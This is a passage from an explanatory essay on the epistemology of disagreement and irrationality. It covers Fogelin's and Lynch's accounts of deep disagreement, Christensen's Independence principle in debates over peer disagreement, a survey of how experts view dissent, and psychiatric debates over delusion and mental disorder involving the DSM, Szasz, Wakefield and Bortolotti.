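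Real patients are seldom so consistent. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed in 1911 that patients who believed they were emperors or popes mostly went on doing routine work around the hospital. A patient who believes he is an emperor but sweeps the floor when a nurse asks him to still holds many ordinary beliefs, and we can appeal to those.

### Deep disagreement

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced the term "deep disagreement" in 1985 for disputes that come from a clash of underlying principles. Aberdein (2022), in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*, quotes his description of the parties, who may be "unbiased, free of prejudice, consistent, coherent, precise and rigorous, yet still disagree". A deep disagreement need not be heated. If a couple shout at each other about where they parked the car, their disagreement is not deep, because they can settle it by going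 to look.

Michael Lynch, another American philosopher, gives four conditions for a disagreement about standards to be deep:

1. The parties share a goal, such as finding out the truth about some subject.
2. They favour different methods, which can lead to incompatible beliefs.
3. They accept no further principle that would settle which method to use.
4. Each can defend their own principle only by a circular argument.

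Vera and Otto meet all four, but Nora and Felix may not meet the third. If they disagree about how much to trust eyewitnesses, they can look up how often eyewitnesses pick out the wrong man, provided they both accept such figures as evidence.

Fogelin thought that argument cannot resolve a deep disagreement, which some philosophers describe as a clash of hinges, because arguing depends on a background of beliefs and preferences that the two sides do not share. That leaves persuasion, which may change people's minds without giving them reasons they already accept. On Fogelin's view, arguing with Otto is pointless if Vera's only aim is to convince him. But people rarely know in advance which principles they share, and they usually find out by arguing. Their audience may learn something too. A child deciding whom to imitate, for example, may not yet be a settled inductivist or counter-inductivist,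 though most children seem to reason inductively about familiar things such as bread from an early age.

Lynch himself has suggested looking for practical reasons. If we had to agree on methods for our public institutions without knowing which ones would favour us, we would want methods that anyone could use, repeat and check. This gives people a reason to prefer weather records to one man's dreams, even if they can't prove that records are more reliable. This argument is less useful against Otto, whose method is entirely public, since anyone can look at the bread's record and expect the opposite.

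Deep disagreements can also arise among people who seem very similar. Aberdein argues that mathematicians disagree deeply when they accept theories whose key concepts cannot be matched. He offers a possible example in the controversy over Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, a problem about adding whole numbers. Mochizuki published a long proposed proof in 2012. Other specialists said one crucial step did not work, while he maintained that they had misunderstood the theory. Aberdein considers whether the intellectual virtues of the people involved could help resolve such a dispute.

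### When someone just as capable disagrees

Philosophers have mostly discussed ordinary disputes, in which epistemic peers (people equally well informed and capable on the question at issue) hold conflicting beliefs. Barker argues in *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement* that a theory of disagreement should also cover disputes in which equally capable people follow conflicting norms.

Suppose you and a friend are splitting a restaurant bill, and in your heads you work out a share of $43 while she gets $45. You have done this many times, and when you disagreed, a calculator showed each of you to be right equally often. Most philosophers agree that you should now be much less confident of $43, and hardly more confident of it than of $45. They disagree about how far this extends to other disagreements. The conciliatory view is that you should generally move towards the opinion of someone you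 have good reason to regard as a peer, while the steadfast view is that you may often keep your own.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen traces the dispute to whether you may use your own reasoning about the disputed matter when you assess how reliable the other person is. He defends a rule called Independence, which forbids this. Without it, you could reason that because the answer is $43 and your friend said $45, you can ignore her. A layman could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way.

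Adam Elga supports the conciliatory view with a different example. You and a friend watch a long series of horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. You consider her an equally good judge, and nobody tells you the official results. If you could be 70 per cent confident of your own verdict each time you disagreed, you would end up practically certain that you were the better judge. You would have reached that conclusion only by comparing your opinions with hers and counting your own as mostly right, which is no better than Roxanne's way of checking her petrol gauge.

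Thomas Kelly objects that the conciliatory view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. One peer has a credence of 0.2, while the other misjudges the evidence and has 0.8. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5, although only one made a mistake. It seems wrong to treat them as equally rational.

Christensen agrees that the two peers are not equally rational. The evidence the second peer misread still gives him another reason to lower his credence. The first has responded properly to everything, including her peer's opinion, which happened to be misleading. Christensen compares her with someone in a drug trial who has a 50 per cent chance of having taken a pill that impairs algebra without her noticing. She should be less sure of her algebra even if the pill was a dummy and all her answers are correct. A bystander who knows that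 she may have taken the pill has no reason to doubt his own algebra.

*More hope for conciliationism* (2025) reports that the conciliatory view has since received "largely negative attention", partly because critics think it relies on false principles. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who thinks peers should split the difference should become less confident of that view, because many capable philosophers reject it.

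Permissivism seems to support the steadfast view, since it allows two peers who disagree to both be rational. But Simpson notes that Christensen and others consider it compatible with the conciliatory view. Even if Nora thinks Felix's verdict is as rational as hers, she may take their disagreement as a reason to doubt that hers is accurate.

### Concluding that the other person is deranged

The conciliatory view looks least plausible in extreme cases. Suppose you work out your share of the bill on paper, check it, repeat it on a reliable calculator and get $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, says it is $45. Most people feel that you can stay confident in your answer and can suspect that something is wrong with her. Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey think this conflicts with Independence, because your only reason to suspect her is that you believe her answer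 is wrong.

Christensen replies that you have another reason, which does not depend on the number 43. Two people who check their sums so carefully will hardly ever get different answers. So when they do, one of them is probably drunk, ill, joking, or only pretending to calculate. You can rule out most of these more easily in your own case than in your friend's, since you know that you are not joking. You could have reasoned this way before you saw the bill. But when you each did the sum once in your head, the most likely explanation was an ordinary slip, which you couldn't rule out in your own case.

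In a second example, based on one of Kelly's, a graduate student in meteorology meets a stranger at a seminar. The stranger seems sensible at first, but then contradicts her on one question after another, until they disagree on more than two dozen largely unrelated questions. It would be odd if she had to become less confident in all her answers. It seems more reasonable to conclude that the stranger is hopeless at meteorology.

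Christensen shows with a model of almanacs that Independence allows this. Suppose 99 per cent of almanacs are right 98 per cent of the time, and the other 1 per cent, from a dreadful publisher, are right only 1 per cent of the time. You know that yours is one of the good ones, but know nothing about the stranger's. If the entries answer yes-or-no questions and the almanacs' errors are independent, we can work out how confident you should be of your first entry as his almanac keeps contradicting yours:

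| Entries checked, all contradicted | Probability that your first entry is right | Probability that his almanac is a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 93% | 86% |
| 3 | over 99% | over 99% |

One disagreement should greatly reduce your trust in your almanac, but after three you should trust it again. You never have to assume that any particular entry is correct.

But you have to know that your almanac is a good one. You might know this about a book from its publisher, though it is harder to know that your own mind is reliable. If the stranger is just as sure of his own sanity, he can make the same calculation and reach the same conclusion about you. Christensen says only that most of us are more confident of our own sanity than of a random other person's, and reasonably so. That is plausible for someone who has no history of strange beliefs and has a few friends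 who would have told them if they seemed deranged. But feeling sane is poor evidence of sanity, since the egg man presumably feels sane too.

The egg man disagrees with everybody. Suppose you have no special information about your almanac, and ten others all contradict one of its entries. If their publishers worked independently, you should be practically certain that your entry is wrong. If all ten publishers copied the entry from one book, the ten almanacs count for little more than one. The egg man's neighbours are like the independent publishers, because each has looked at him for themselves. He also trusts people's eyesight about other things, such as what someone else is eating for breakfast. So he has a reason to doubt his belief that does not presuppose that he is a man. Being in a minority can be strong evidence of being wrong, though Russell was right that the two are not the same.

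A harder case is a man in an aluminium foil hat who says he has seen Elvis in his morning waffle. He says Elvis told him that most people are massively deluded and that only those in foil hats can think straight. He disputes nearly everything you might use to assess him, including the claim that you are not deluded, so Independence seems to leave you no grounds for dismissing him.

Christensen answers by distinguishing two rules for revising beliefs. Under the first, you revise unless you have independent reason to think yourself more reliable than your opponent. This would lead to scepticism, because nobody has such a reason once an opponent disputes almost everything. Under the second, you revise to the extent that you have good independent reason to think your opponent about as reliable as you are. You had such a reason with your friend at the restaurant, but you have almost none with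 the man in the hat, so you can ignore him. Christensen therefore favours the second rule.

This allows you to keep your beliefs without begging the question, but it does not by itself show that the man is deranged. To conclude that he is, you have to rely on your beliefs about hats, waffles and Elvis, all of which he disputes. This begs the question against him, as Vera does against Otto when she uses induction to criticise him. Your conclusion could still be true, but the man could say the same about his argument against you.

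Political disputes are less extreme. Elga describes two friends who disagree about abortion and many related moral, religious and factual questions. He thinks that if we set all these questions aside, there is no fact about how reliable either considers the other. Christensen doubts this, since each still knows that the other is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. On his view, the pressure to revise their beliefs gradually weakens as the area of disagreement grows. That is a sensible result, though it means that people who disagree about more things have less reason to listen to one another.

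Philosophers still dispute the Independence rule. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents new counterexamples to it and proposes a revised version that avoids them.

### What experts make of dissenting experts

Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, asked people how they respond to such disputes. Their 3,367 participants were 457 climate scientists, 200 climate policy experts, 99 astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, 697 Dublin undergraduates and 1,914 alumni of the State University of New York at Buffalo. The students and alumni stood in for the educated public. The astrophysicists answered questions about cosmic rays, and everyone else answered questions about climate change. About half of the participants rated the statements below from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).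 The table gives the average ratings.

| Statement, shortened | Climate scientists | Policy experts | Students | Alumni | Astrophysicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally informed experts can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| When equally informed people disagree with me, I sometimes become less confident | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
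| When an expert rejects the dominant view, I usually wonder how well informed they are | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Lasting disagreement may mean that there is more than one correct theory | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

On average, the astrophysicists were conciliatory and the other groups were steadfast. The climate scientists were the least willing to accept that the same data could reasonably support different conclusions, and both groups of climate experts tended to doubt that dissenters were well informed. People who accepted that equally informed experts could reasonably disagree were more likely to become less confident when others disagreed with them, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

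Beebe and colleagues point out that people with little expertise often appear in the media as climate experts, which seldom happens with cosmic rays. A climate scientist can therefore have a reason to be suspicious of a dissenter before hearing the argument, which is the kind of reason that Independence requires, so we shouldn't conclude that climate scientists are closed-minded. The astrophysicists also work with scarcer data. Since the groups answered questions about different subjects, we can't tell from the survey whether they have different standards or apply similar standards to different situations.

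The last row of the table shows some sympathy among students and alumni for a kind of relativism. But the statement is only that there "may" be more than one correct theory, and people might agree because they think two theories could each describe part of the climate correctly.

### Delusion and the exemption for culture

Psychiatrists have to decide whether an unusual belief is a sign of illness. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) describes delusions as fixed beliefs that people do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The glossary of the current edition, revised in 2022, defines a delusion more fully as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that someone firmly holds despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The belief must also be "not ordinarily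 accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture", so articles of religious faith are exempt.

The manual's definition seems to reflect Russell's worry, since it twice mentions what other people believe. But an unusual belief does not count as a delusion unless the person has also reasoned badly and ignored the evidence. Clinicians who forget this can make serious mistakes. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, whose husband had been US attorney general, began telling reporters about illegal activities in the Nixon administration. Many people dismissed her as unstable, but the Watergate investigations later confirmed much of what she had said. Psychologists now use the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases where a clinician mistakes a true but improbable story for a delusion.

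The exemption for culture may be less relativist than it looks. The same belief can count as a delusion in one society and not in another, but the difference can be explained by how each person came to hold it. A Zande farmer who blamed his brother's death on a witch was not deluded, but a Dublin accountant with no such background who blamed a witch might be. The farmer learned about witches as he learned most other things, from people he had good reason to trust. His belief is false, but it gives us no reason to suspect that anything is wrong with him. The accountant had no such teachers, so we need another explanation for his belief.

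This explanation works less well when people with unusual beliefs find each other. In a 2006 study, Vaughan Bell and colleagues collected ten internet accounts by people who said that others were controlling their minds with hidden technology. Three psychiatrists independently judged that the accounts were very likely the product of delusions. But the websites linked to one another, and the people who wrote them formed a community that took such beliefs for granted. Read literally, the definition might imply that these people would stop being deluded if enough others shared their beliefs. A clinician can avoid this conclusion by asking whether someone got the belief from the group or joined the group because of it.

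Bell, Peter Halligan and Hadyn Ellis reviewed the published studies in 2006 and found that clinicians generally agreed well on whether a patient had delusions, but much less on whether a delusion was "bizarre", meaning roughly that it could not possibly be true. Partly for this reason, the 2013 edition of the DSM stopped giving bizarre delusions special weight in diagnosing schizophrenia. Agreement about whole diagnoses is sometimes lower still. In field trials for that edition, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for major depression.

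Good agreement among clinicians suggests that they are not just reporting individual tastes, which would vary more. But it doesn't show that they are detecting an illness, because people with the same training can also agree about things that aren't illnesses, such as bad manners.

### A diagnosis and a vote

American psychiatrists once widely regarded homosexuality as a mental disorder, and the first two editions of the DSM listed it as one. In December 1973 the American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted to remove it. Opponents demanded a referendum, and 58 per cent of the members who voted in 1974 upheld the decision. Critics have questioned ever since what makes a condition an illness if a profession can settle the matter by vote.

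The vote decided what the manual would list, but the psychiatrists also had evidence to consider. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had published a study of 30 homosexual and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, matched for age, education and intelligence. Experts who saw the men's results on standard personality tests could not tell the two groups apart and rated them equally well adjusted. Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function, and that homosexuality as such did neither.

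This criticism rested partly on psychiatrists' own scientific standards, by which they had used a poor sample. They had based their view largely on patients, who had sought help because they were unhappy. But they could not determine from evidence alone how much distress or impairment should count as a disorder. As a compromise, they kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their homosexuality, and removed the last version of it only in 1987. We learn more from the episode about the word "disorder" than about "irrational", because being attracted to men is not a belief and involves no mistake in reasoning.

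### Norms, dysfunction and ordinary irrationality

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued in "The Myth of Mental Illness" (1960) that diagnosis enforces social norms under the name of medicine. He pointed out that a patient's claim to be Napoleon counts as a symptom only if the observer believes it is false, so the psychiatrist has to compare the patient's beliefs with his own and those of his society. Szasz thought that a real disease is a departure from an anatomical or physiological norm, whereas "mental illness" is a metaphor for problems in living. He therefore opposed involuntary confinement and treatment.

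There are good historical examples to support Szasz. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, proposed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease called drapetomania. But a judgement does not enforce a norm merely because it compares someone's beliefs with the observer's. A teacher who marks a sum wrong also compares the pupil's answer with her own, and the sum may really be wrong. Calling someone ill goes further than calling them mistaken, and Szasz was right to ask what justifies that step.

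In 1992 the American philosopher and social worker Jerome Wakefield answered by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction occurs when a mechanism in a person fails to do what evolution designed it to do, which Wakefield considers a matter of fact. Whether the result is harmful depends on the values of the person's society. Cartwright was therefore wrong to call wanting to escape from slavery a disorder, even by the standards of a slave-owning society, because it is not a failure of any mechanism. And even if someone showed that homosexuality involved a dysfunction, it would not be a disorder unless it also did harm.

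If Wakefield is right, calling someone mad is partly a factual claim and partly a value judgement. Critics reply that we know little about what our minds evolved to do, and that some abilities whose failure we treat as a disorder, such as reading, are too recent to have evolved. His account also separates madness from irrationality. Evolution favours beliefs that help us to survive and have children, which need not be true or well supported, so a mind working just as it evolved to might be irrationally optimistic. If Otto had reasoned his way to counter-induction in a philosophy seminar, he too might be thoroughly irrational without having a disorder.

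In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that people with delusions often ignore evidence, contradict themselves and fail to act on what they say they believe, but that other people do these things too. A woman with Capgras delusion says that an impostor has replaced her husband, yet may make no effort to find the real one. Many drivers believe they are better than average and explain away their accidents. Bortolotti thinks delusions are typically more severe cases of common failings, and that irrationality alone cannot make them pathological.

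An experiment from 1988 supports her to some extent. S. F. Huq, Philippa Garety and David Hemsley told participants that beads were coming from one of two jars. One jar held 85 per cent beads of one colour and 15 per cent of another, and the other jar held the reverse. Participants could see as many beads as they liked before deciding which jar it was. People with delusions decided sooner than the others, and later studies have often found the same. But if the first two beads are the same colour, then by Bayes' rule one jar is already 97 per cent probable. The researchers remarked that the patients had arguably stopped at a rational point and that the others were too cautious. Deciding so quickly may still do harm in everyday life, where evidence about other people is seldom that clear.

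Under Bortolotti's argument, believing that one is a poached egg is still just as irrational, but we need a further reason to say that the man who believes it is ill. She looks for that reason in how much a belief disrupts a person's life. If he is so afraid of breaking that he no longer leaves his room, he needs help, even if some of his neighbours have beliefs that are just as badly supported.
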